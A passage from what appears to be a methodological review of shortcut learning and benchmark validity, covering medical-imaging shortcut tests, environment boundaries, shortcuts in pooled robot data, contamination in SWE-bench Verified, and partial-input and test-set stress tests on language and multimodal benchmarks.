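Nyström and colleagues also checked whether age and sex were shortcuts. Training their networks to predict age or sex from other ECGs had made them better at detecting heart attacks later, but perhaps only because the networks could then estimate a patient's age and sex. To test this, they added age and sex directly to each network's predictions. One type of network still did better with the earlier training (0.850) than without it (0.814), so age and sex did not explain the whole gain. The networks may still have used age to detect heart attacks.

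*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a method for cues that someone suspects but nobody recorded. The researchers built networks that each respond to one named property, such as contrast or sharpness, and ran these "detectives" on five COVID-19 X-ray datasets.

Another group of tests looks for a suspected attribute in a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that it computes from each image before making a prediction. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combine more than 20 such tests in one program. Write E for the embedding, A for an attribute such as sex, and Y for the diagnosis. The program looks for signs that

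I(E; A | Y) > 0,

where I is the conditional mutual information. In words, among patients with the same diagnosis, does the embedding still give information about their sex?

Finding an attribute in a model's embedding doesn't show that the model relies on it. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for the size of the heart and one for the patient's sex, and the final layer uses only the heart size. Deleting the patient's sex would not change any prediction. Cajas and colleagues make the same point, and treat finding an attribute as a reason to investigate further.

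Some of the individual tests are also unreliable. On artificial embeddings with no shortcut, three of them reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of 12 tests to agree removed the false alarms. On embeddings from Stanford's X-rays, six to eight of 13 tests detected sex, but only three to five of ten did once the researchers left out those three. Even that count may be too high, because a fourth test always raised false alarms on embeddings of 512 numbers, and some of the X-ray embeddings have 768.

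### What each test needs to know

| Test | What someone must know beforehand | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping a cue between images | The cue and where it appears | The model relies on it in those images |
| Varying an attribute's encoding | The attribute and its value for each patient | This kind of model uses it in a way that makes performance uneven |
| Predicting the label from metadata | Which acquisition details might matter, and their recorded values | The details could serve as a shortcut |
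| Searching the embeddings | The attribute and its value for each patient | The model carries the information, whether or not it uses it |
| Shuffling the inputs | Nothing about the cue | Something that survives shuffling predicts the label |

Shuffling is the only one of these tests that can warn a team about a cue nobody has thought of. The shuffled-data score of 0.80 for the Kaggle COVID-19 images would have been such a warning. A team could then look for the cause and use one of the other tests to check whether its model relied on it.

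Shuffling still relies on the assumption that the disease leaves no trace in the histogram, and it may miss small cues such as the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray.

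## What a clear environment boundary requires

Every estimate so far assumes a boundary between two environments and predicts a model's score in the untested one. If someone draws that boundary badly, the score can be high or low for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

We propose five conditions for a clear boundary. They are our own synthesis, not an established standard.

1. The rule for which cases belong to which side doesn't depend on the model's results.
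2. The shortcut's link to the label changes across the boundary, while the intended signal's link stays the same.
3. The model has had no training on data from the far side.
4. Labels and scores mean the same thing on both sides.
5. Someone has named the target environment.

A team that wants to detect shortcuts needs the link between the shortcut and the label to change from one environment to another. A hospital doesn't need that change if it only wants to forecast its model's score at one particular clinic.

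### What fails without each condition

Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 outside cases. A researcher who picks 50 of them after seeing the results could create an "environment" where its accuracy is anywhere from 0.60 to 1.00. Estimates from held-out sites then fail, because their prediction interval is based on treating the site scores as a sample of sites, not a selection of good or bad results. The external score is also no longer a fair standard for judging the other methods. Searching for the worst cases is still legitimate if the researcher reports the result as a worst case.

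If the shortcut works equally well in the new environment, the shuffling estimate tends to be too low, and a good external score doesn't show that the model ignores the shortcut. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark with planted shortcuts, describes this problem in WILDS-FMOW, an older set of satellite images. The test images are several years newer than the training images, but the later date doesn't reverse the misleading correlations in the training data. Waterbirds, the set of bird photographs with land and water backgrounds, has the opposite problem, a known shortcut but no new environment.

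The shortcut's correlation with the label may also have to change a lot between environments. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports experiments with shortcuts planted in clinical data. When the planted correlation was extreme, ordinary training produced models that relied on it completely and did worse than chance where it reversed. One comparison model did extremely well in the reversed environment, but only by relying on the reversed shortcut. So even when the change is large, a high score doesn't prove that a model uses the intended signal.

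The link between the intended signal and the label has to stay the same across environments. Otherwise, milder or unfamiliar disease could cause a drop in performance that the shuffling estimate can't account for and that would make a shortcut test misleading.

Training a model on data from the far side of the boundary makes its measured external score too high, and does the same to any estimate from held-out sites. A sound shuffling estimate could then look too pessimistic next to the inflated score. Training here includes using far-side data to choose between versions of a model or to correct for scanner differences, as the autism program described earlier did.

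Differences in labelling affect every method, especially reweighting, which assumes that "sick" means the same in the target's published table as in the internal data. We calculated from the counts in Ong Ly and colleagues that 23% of the Stanford X-rays carry the label "edema" (fluid in the lungs), compared with 10% of the Boston ones and 2% of the NIH ones. This gap could come from differences in the patients or in the labelling rules, and we can't tell which from the counts.

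Users of an estimate need to name the target environment because the choice of target affects what counts as a shortcut. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that researchers concerned with generalisation typically call a correlation spurious when it doesn't hold at test time. By that definition, the same cue can be spurious for one target and harmless for another. Without a named target, there is no table for reweighting to match and no population of sites for a prediction interval to describe. The shuffling estimate can still be calculated, but users can dismiss any error by claiming they meant a different hospital.

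### Two hospitals and two departments

The table gives our judgement of five boundaries.

| Boundary | Membership fixed | Shortcut changes, signal stays | No training on far side | Labels and scores match | Target named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston X-rays → Stanford X-rays | Yes | Yes for brightness cues, otherwise unknown | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Diagnostic CT → radiotherapy-planning CT | Yes | Probably | Unknown, patients may overlap | Unknown | Yes |
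| Pooled robot data → a held-out part | Only by dataset name | No, the tasks change too | Yes | Depends on the part | Yes |
| Benchmark → rewritten twin | If the rule comes first | Only for cues the rewriting alters | Doubtful | If someone checks | Yes |
| Benchmark → real use | Rarely | Unknown | Unknown | Usually not | Rarely |

The Boston and Stanford X-rays come closest to meeting all five. Each image falls on one side of the boundary according to its hospital, and the researchers scored only conditions labeled in both datasets. The model trained on shuffled Boston images had an AUROC of 0.50 on shuffled Stanford images, so the brightness cues it had learned did not work there. That result doesn't cover cues that shuffling destroys, such as chest drains.

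A boundary within one organisation can be sharper than one between two organisations. Ong Ly and colleagues trained a network to detect interstitial lung disease on diagnostic CT scans from several Toronto hospitals, and tested it on radiotherapy planning scans from one of those hospitals, Princess Margaret Cancer Centre. The AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.66, a much larger drop than between Boston and Stanford.

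The two departments used different scanners. The planning scans were corrected for breathing, showed patients in a modified position, and had slices 2 mm thick, while the diagnostic scans mostly had 3 mm slices. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that a shortcut could arise in the diagnostic scans because doctors who suspect the disease may order scans designed to confirm it, and otherwise order generic ones. Radiotherapy scans serve the same purpose for every patient, so the type of scan should reveal little about lung disease. This fits the shuffled model's scores, which fell from 0.85 on diagnostic scans to 0.52 on planning scans.

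Some patients may appear in both the diagnostic and planning datasets. Princess Margaret contributed to both, the scan dates overlap (2010 to 2018 for diagnostic scans and 2004 to 2015 for planning scans), and people with lung cancer often have a diagnostic scan before treatment. The researchers kept each patient's scans together when they divided a dataset, but they report no check for patients who appear in both. A network could score higher by recognising a patient's anatomy, and because only 55 planning scans showed the disease, even a few shared patients could noticeably affect the score.

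Shortcuts may not account for the whole drop, because the intended signal may also have changed. Every planning patient had lung cancer, and a tumour could hide or resemble scarring. A radiologist with 15 years of experience confirmed the target disease in all 1,366 positive diagnostic scans, but the researchers don't describe a similar check for the planning scans.

### Hidden environments in pooled robot data

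A pooled dataset can contain environment boundaries that nobody planned. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings of robots. Laboratories made the recordings separately, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In a selection of 27 of the collection's sub-datasets, only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of sub-dataset pairs shared any task.

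A robot can therefore infer its task from the scene without using its instructions. In a simulated test, the researchers told three robot models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, which is a task from a different sub-dataset.

Xing and colleagues measure the problem with normalised mutual information. Let u be the task and v an irrelevant factor, such as the camera angle. H is the entropy in bits, which measures how varied a factor is, and I is how many bits v reveals about u. The measure is

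Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v)/(H(u) + H(v)).

Take two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no camera angles, and in which the angle is unrelated to the task within each one. The formula then becomes

Ī = 4/(C + 4),

where C is the sum of the four entropies inside the sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one task and one angle, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the camera reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four angles in each, C is 8 and Ī is 1/3.

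The researchers conclude that variety within sub-datasets weakens shortcuts. But I is exactly one bit in both examples, because the angle still reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from. Variety lowers Ī only because the angle leaves more of the task undetermined. It narrows eight possible tasks to four, whereas in the less varied example it narrows two to one. Sharing a task between the sub-datasets does reduce I.

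They tested this with a real robot arm and π0, a pretrained robot model. In the training data, the robot always put a tissue bag on a plate in view of the left camera and a snack bag in view of the right one, with 20 demonstrations of each. Both bags were on the table every time. They then swapped the cameras and gave each trial a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with that camera in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

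| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original two tasks | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Plus a third task filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third task acts as a bridge. By our calculation, if it makes up half of the recordings, the camera provides half a bit of information about the task instead of one bit. The experiment had only 10 trials per condition, people judged the videos, and the third task also added training data. Still, a rise from 0.20 to 0.75 is unlikely to be due to chance.

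More variety can also make a model generalize worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. One model's success rate on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero.

Neither of the usual internal tests works well on such a collection. A random split puts the same pairs of scene and task in the training and test sets, so the shortcut still works on the test set. Holding out a sub-dataset changes the scene but nearly always changes the tasks too, so a low score may just mean that the robot never learned those tasks. Swapping the cameras gives a much clearer boundary because the tasks stay the same and only their link with the camera changes.

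Sub-dataset names don't always mark the right environment boundaries either. In one sub-dataset, recorded at a Berkeley laboratory, people moved around in the background while the tasks changed over time, so background and task became linked. Another consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. A team that relied on the names would treat each of these sub-datasets as one environment.

### Benchmarks, rewritten benchmarks and real use

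For general-purpose models, the source environment is often a benchmark, and the target is either a rewritten version of the benchmark or the work people want the model to do.

A rewritten twin might change the names and numbers in a maths question but keep the method of solving it. The boundary is clear if the writers choose the rule for rewriting before they see any scores. If they keep only the rewritten questions that current models get wrong, a drop is guaranteed for those models. The twin also tests only the cues that rewriting alters. New numbers make a memorised answer useless, for example, but they don't affect a habit of choosing the longest option. Someone has to check that each new question still has one correct answer and is no harder than the old one. (The next section covers the scores on such benchmarks.)

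The boundary between a benchmark and real use is much less clear. Evaluation researchers discuss it as external validity. The RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) defines external validity as the extent to which results can stand in for a model's behaviour outside the evaluation, and contrasts it with internal validity, the extent to which results are true within the evaluation.

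Paskov and colleagues give Meta's safety testing of Llama 3 as an example of weak external validity. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but not how it behaved after someone had removed its safeguards, which can be done cheaply by further training. In this case the model itself changes across the boundary, and none of the estimates in earlier sections account for that. Paskov and colleagues recommend that evaluators document how the test conditions resemble and differ from the real ones.

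*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) defines external validity as whether an evaluation generalises across environments or settings. It argues that validity depends on both the benchmark and the claim someone bases on its score. A high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. The textbook questions are a target environment that someone could sample and test. "Human-level reasoning" has no external score to estimate until someone specifies which tasks it covers.

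### When nobody outside knows the training data

In the hospital studies, the researchers knew which images the model had trained on. Developers of models trained on much of the web usually don't disclose all the training data, so an outsider can't show that any public benchmark comes from outside the training environments.

For a pretrained model, "internal data" is also ambiguous. It could mean the web-scale pretraining mixture, the smaller set of examples used to adapt the model afterwards, or the benchmark's questions, which the model may never have trained on. The shuffling estimate depends on this choice because it requires retraining the same model on shuffled internal data. Retraining from scratch on shuffled web-scale data is impractical. If a team instead adapts the pretrained model to shuffled examples, the model keeps what it learned in pretraining, including any shortcuts.

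Contamination creates a further problem. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of a benchmark's answers and has an accuracy of a on the other questions. Its score is

c + (1 − c)a.

A score of 0.70 could mean that the model memorised nothing and is right 70% of the time, or that it memorised half the answers and is right 40% of the time on the rest. You can't tell which from the score alone, and the two cases imply very different performance on new questions.

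Paskov and colleagues list evidence against contamination under internal validity, whereas we treat contamination as a fault in the boundary. The two views are compatible, because contamination makes the score misleading about the ability the benchmark is meant to test, and that error carries over into every forecast based on the score.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. Each comes from a bug report or feature request that someone resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the old code, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see.

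OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a search for contamination in three models from different companies: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, another model, GPT-5, had 15 turns to try to draw out details that the model under test could know only from training. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the problem statement for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's ID.

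GPT-5 was given the correct fixes, so it could have leaked them in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the cases of strong contamination, and people reviewed the published examples. There is therefore strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. But OpenAI does not estimate how many problems each model had seen or how much this raised the scores.

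The audit also found faults in the tests. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests (35.5%) required details of one particular solution, and others (18.8%) checked for features missing from the problem description. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 did not solve consistently, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed.

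The two faults reinforce each other. One test fails any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem. A skilled programmer would probably fail it, but a model that had memorized the original fix could pass. In another case, the hidden tests required a parameter that GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning, recalled from a project's release notes.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. These make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses and earlier models may have solved some of them too.

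Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by the research group Epoch AI, the group uses only 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and in February 2026 it significantly upgraded the software through which models work on them. A difference between scores from before and after the upgrade could therefore come from the software rather than the models. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

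### Partial repairs

The most direct fix is to keep the test private. OpenAI cites its GDPval benchmark, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also launched a programme to evaluate models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

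Publishing only a random half of a benchmark's questions allows a rough measure of contamination, which is the gap between the public and private scores. However, outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes, and testing a model through its developer's service sends the questions to the developer. Keeping questions private also doesn't make them more like real work.

A benchmark that replaces a contaminated one can have other faults. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, where its search found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The new benchmark was better separated from the training data, but its scores still didn't reliably measure whether a solution was correct.

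Another fix is to use only questions written after the model's training cutoff. The date makes it simple to decide which questions belong, but the questions must be replaced when a newer model comes out, and a new question can still closely copy an old one. A model with web access can also look up answers published since its cutoff.

A lower score on newer questions doesn't prove contamination, since the newer questions may be harder. Difficulty is the more likely explanation if a second model, whose training ended later, shows an equally large drop on the same questions.

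The last repair is to declare the target population, such as all bug reports filed this year in a stated list of projects, and draw the test questions from it at random. This makes clear what the score is meant to represent. The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

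Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can have the same estimate but very different uncertainty. Suppose a model always answers the same 160 of 200 questions correctly and the other 40 wrongly. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 0.80, because repeating the test would change nothing. Its generalised accuracy is also estimated at 0.80, but a different 200 questions would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/200), or 0.028, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.86. A second model that always gets 166 right is certainly better on this benchmark, but may be no better on similar questions.

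Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and compared simple averages with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how able each model is and how hard each question is. A simple version is

ln(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = a_j − b_i, with b_i ~ Normal(0, σ²),

where p_ij is the probability that model j answers question i correctly, a_j is the model's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty. Averaging p_ij over the whole distribution of difficulties gives the generalised accuracy. This approach produced narrower intervals than simple averages, at the price of more assumptions about the questions.

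Generalised accuracy still describes the source environment. It is M(f, P) in the notation of the first section, and its interval doesn't cover a different target Q. The word "similar" also doesn't specify the mix of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, were particularly hard for the 22 models. A laboratory that mainly asks about chemistry should therefore expect a lower score than the benchmark's overall generalised accuracy, even if its questions are otherwise like the benchmark's.

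## Shortcut tests on general-purpose benchmarks

The shuffling estimate of Ong Ly and colleagues requires a model that someone can train twice, plenty of labelled cases and a score with a known chance level. These conditions usually hold for a hospital's image classifier but not for a general-purpose model. A brief search of preprints and the web found nobody who had applied the estimate to a general-purpose benchmark.

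The nearest precedent is in reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) reports that Si and colleagues shuffled the words of the passages in 2019. This was one of several tests that pointed to statistical cues in five multiple-choice datasets. Si and colleagues were looking for faults in the datasets, and the survey mentions no attempt to predict a score elsewhere.

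### Why shuffling is hard to transfer

Retraining a general-purpose model on shuffled data is impractical, and benchmarks are also small. A test set with a fifth of SWE-bench Verified, for example, has only 100 problems. If a model scored 0.80 on them and a copy trained on shuffled data scored 0.45, the standard errors would be 0.04 and 0.05. Even if subtracting the second score from the first were valid, the estimate would have a 95% interval of about ±0.13, assuming independent errors.

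Many benchmarks ask for free-form answers, such as a number or a working program. These benchmarks have no positive and negative cases to rank, so AUROC doesn't apply, and the chance of guessing a correct program is practically zero. A model given a scrambled bug report would also solve almost nothing. With both scores near zero, the estimate would equal the source score. This would happen even if the model had memorised the published fixes, because scrambling the report destroys the wording that would trigger recall of the fix.

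### Withholding part of the input

Researchers who study language benchmarks more often use partial-input tests, in which a model has to answer without something it should need, such as the question or the image. Withholding that input is also a bias transform, since it removes the intended signal and keeps any cues in the rest of the input.

The best-known early results come from natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. showed that classifiers could predict the label from the hypothesis alone, even though the correct label depends on the premise. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang et al., 2025) reports that these classifiers did much better than always choosing the most common label. One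 cue they could use was negation, because hypotheses with words like "not" were often contradictions.

Ho and colleagues describe a more extreme case from the same year. On one task in bAbI, a set of reading exercises, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for the best standard model.

Large language models can take such tests without extra training. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks but not the questions. Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer would have.

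The highest score was 0.585, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed which answers were correct.

Newer models can also answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models this way, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 0.557 on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

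### A four-option example

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a benchmark with four options per question, and 0.45 when it sees only the options. Guessing would score 0.25. If we use the options-only score in place of the shuffled-data score, and 0.25 as chance, the formula gives

0.80 − 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.60.

Would the model get this score on a version of the benchmark without the cues? For example, the model might get 135 of 300 four-option questions right from the options alone. We would expect this if it could infer 80 answers from the options and guessed the other 220, getting 55 of them right. With the full input, it might get 240 right, which we would expect if it could work out 220 answers and guessed the other 80, getting 20 of them right.

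The model can get 80 of those 220 answers from the options alone, so it must know the other 140 from the question. The two scores don't show how many of the 80 it also knows from the question. The table shows what would happen if someone rewrote the options to remove the cues without making the questions harder.

| Of the 80 answers the options give away, the model also knows | Answers known in the cue-free version | Expected lucky guesses | Cue-free score |
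|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Half | 180 | 30 | 0.70 |
| All | 220 | 20 | 0.80 |

The formula is right only if the model knows none of the answers it could have guessed. This is the problem of overlapping signals described in the section on the subtraction's premises. It may be worse here because the options are most likely to give away the answers to easy questions, which a capable model would probably know anyway.

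The cue-free score could also be below 0.60. Suppose the model finds 40 of the 140 answers by choosing the option that shares the most words with the question. The options-only test can't detect this cue because it hides the question. If the rewriting also removed this cue, and the model could only guess on the 80 questions whose options had given away the answer, it would answer 100 questions without guessing and guess 50 of the other 200 correctly, for a score of 0.50.

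### Inferring the missing question

A model can also answer correctly without seeing the question by inferring what it was. If the options are Venus, Earth, Mars and Neptune, the question might well be which planet is farthest from the Sun. This inference requires some knowledge of astronomy, so the answer isn't just a product of badly written options, but the formula still counts it against the model.

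Balepur and colleagues (2024) tested several explanations for the options-only scores. To check for memorisation, they kept the question but made all four options identical, left them blank or removed them, so that a model could name the correct letter only if it had seen the item before. Only one score was above the baseline, and only slightly. This makes exact memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the test could have missed a model that had seen the options in a different order.

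They also asked the models to judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options without the question, so the models were probably comparing the options with one another.

Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 guessed a question that one of the options could answer and then chose the correct answer. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

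In the 2025 study, one of the researchers took 180 explanations that three newer models wrote before answering on ARC and sorted them by strategy. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but more of them recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to infer the question. When a model inferred a question, it matched the original 83% of the time if the model answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly.

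These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on them, including whether the explanations mentioned cues that the researchers had planted in the options. The explanations passed, but the researchers still treat them as soft evidence. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

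One item illustrates a real flaw. The question, which was hidden from the model, asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Given only the options (a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. This confirms that it had used the kitchen cue when the question was hidden, but doesn't show that it needs the cue when it can read the question.

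### Answering without the image

The same test works for questions about pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models often described images that weren't there, and on average they kept 70% to 80% of their normal scores. All four models date from 2025, and the search found no comparable results for models released in 2026.

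The wording of the prompt affects the result. On the three benchmarks compared, GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess. The researchers think the model can use additional cues when it behaves as if an image were present. A partial-input score measures how a model performs with a particular prompt, and a different prompt might give a higher score.

For three of the benchmarks, they also built a "cleaned" subset by removing every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image. These subsets allow a rough check of the transposed formula. We calculated the estimates below from the published scores and counts, using a chance score of 25% for MMMU-Pro (college-level questions with four options) and 20% for the other two, which have five options.

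| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Transposed estimate | Cleaned subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 53% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 43% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 61% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 42% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 37% | 39.1% |
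| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 60% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 38% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 39% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 57% | 23.2% |

The estimate is close for two of the models on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions. It is 11 to 25 points too low on MMMU-Pro, and 16 to 33 points too high on MicroVQA, which uses microscope images.

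This isn't a fair test of the formula, however, because the cleaned subset isn't a cue-free version of the benchmark. A model that gives the same answers with or without the images would score zero on the subset, well below chance, because every question it got right without the images has been removed. Something similar may have happened on MicroVQA, where GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned subset even with the images.

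The cleaning also removes many sound questions by chance. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions (1 − 0.75³). The share of MMMU-Pro that the cleaning removed, 75%, is therefore a poor estimate of how many of its questions are faulty. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating scores on the cleaned subsets as absolute measures, and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

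The counts also don't support the paper's claim that every model scored more points without images than it gained from seeing them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its gain also exceeded its no-image score on MedXpertQA-MM, by a smaller margin.

Asadi and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to a shuffled-data score. They trained a small language model that can't process images on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the private test questions, it did better than all the frontier models they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The question text therefore contains strong cues. But the frontier models scored lower, so they weren't making full use of those cues, and the experiment doesn't show whether they used them at all.

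### Training on the test set

Most multimodal benchmarks have no public training set. Brown and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested for age shortcuts) therefore propose that designers look for cues in a benchmark before releasing it by training a model on only the text of the test set.

They distinguish two ways a model can answer a visual question without using the image or video. It may have learned the answer in its general training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or it may learn a pattern in the benchmark's answers. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, which tests basic visual skills on still images, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them.

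An ordinary blind test mainly measures what a model already knows. The proposed test, called the Test-set Stress-Test (TsT), measures what it could learn:

1. Divide the benchmark's questions at random into five folds.
2. Train a language model on the questions, options and correct answers in four folds, without the images.
3. Test it on the fifth fold, again without the images.
4. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it.
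5. Subtract the score that the same model had before any of this training.

For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, the score depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The average over all questions measures how much of the benchmark is solvable without images, and the individual scores show which questions to inspect. The whole procedure took 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, using Qwen2-7B, a fairly small open model.

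A shortcut works in all random folds, which is normally a weakness but is an advantage in this test. The model has no access to the images, so any improvement on the held-out fold must come from a pattern in the text that the folds share.

| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
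| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The changes come from unrounded scores.) VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, which makes patterns easy to learn. MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, showed almost no learnable pattern, even though an older model, GPT-4o, got 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions right without the images. GPT-4o was probably using knowledge from its general training. A designer who saw only the 52.3% might try to rebalance the answers, which wouldn't help much.

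MMStar is a useful control because its designers chose questions that need the image. Before training, the blind model scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (24.2 and 25.5). Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar, a difference between the benchmarks that an ordinary blind test did not show.

The size of the gain depends on how the researchers score the answers. Before training, the model often answered CV-Bench questions with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave those answers the score expected from random guessing. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, partly because training had taught the model the answer format. On MMMU, counting correct answers instead of averaging probabilities changes the result from −0.7 to +5.4.

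A simpler version, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), shows which cues matter because it uses features such as the type of object in the question. On questions about an object's size, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that relies on common answers. Almost all of its success came from using the average size of each type of object. Dishwashers, for example, averaged 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model could answer accurately without the video. A benchmark designer could remove the dishwasher questions or add dishwashers of unusual sizes.

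Some of the patterns come from questions about the same room. Keeping all of a room's questions in one fold lowered the forest's overall score from 43.0 to 38.8. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned wasn't specific to a room.

### From a weak benchmark to a model's score

The test shows that shortcuts are available in VSI-Bench but doesn't show that any particular multimodal model uses them. Brown and colleagues examined this by training LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions made from the same templates but about other rooms. Its score with the videos rose from 36.7 to 57.1, but its score without them rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7.

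Better vision may account for more than 1.6 of the 20.4 points, because the model could have learned to see better on the same questions that it also learned to guess, as in the four-option example. The blind score measures only what the model can do without the video, and the model could behave quite differently with it.

The researchers then used these findings to write rules for each type of question, and removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions with them. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the videos fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same share of questions at random left it at 12.4, so the rules found questions on which the text was unusually helpful. For five of the other six models tested, the gap changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points.

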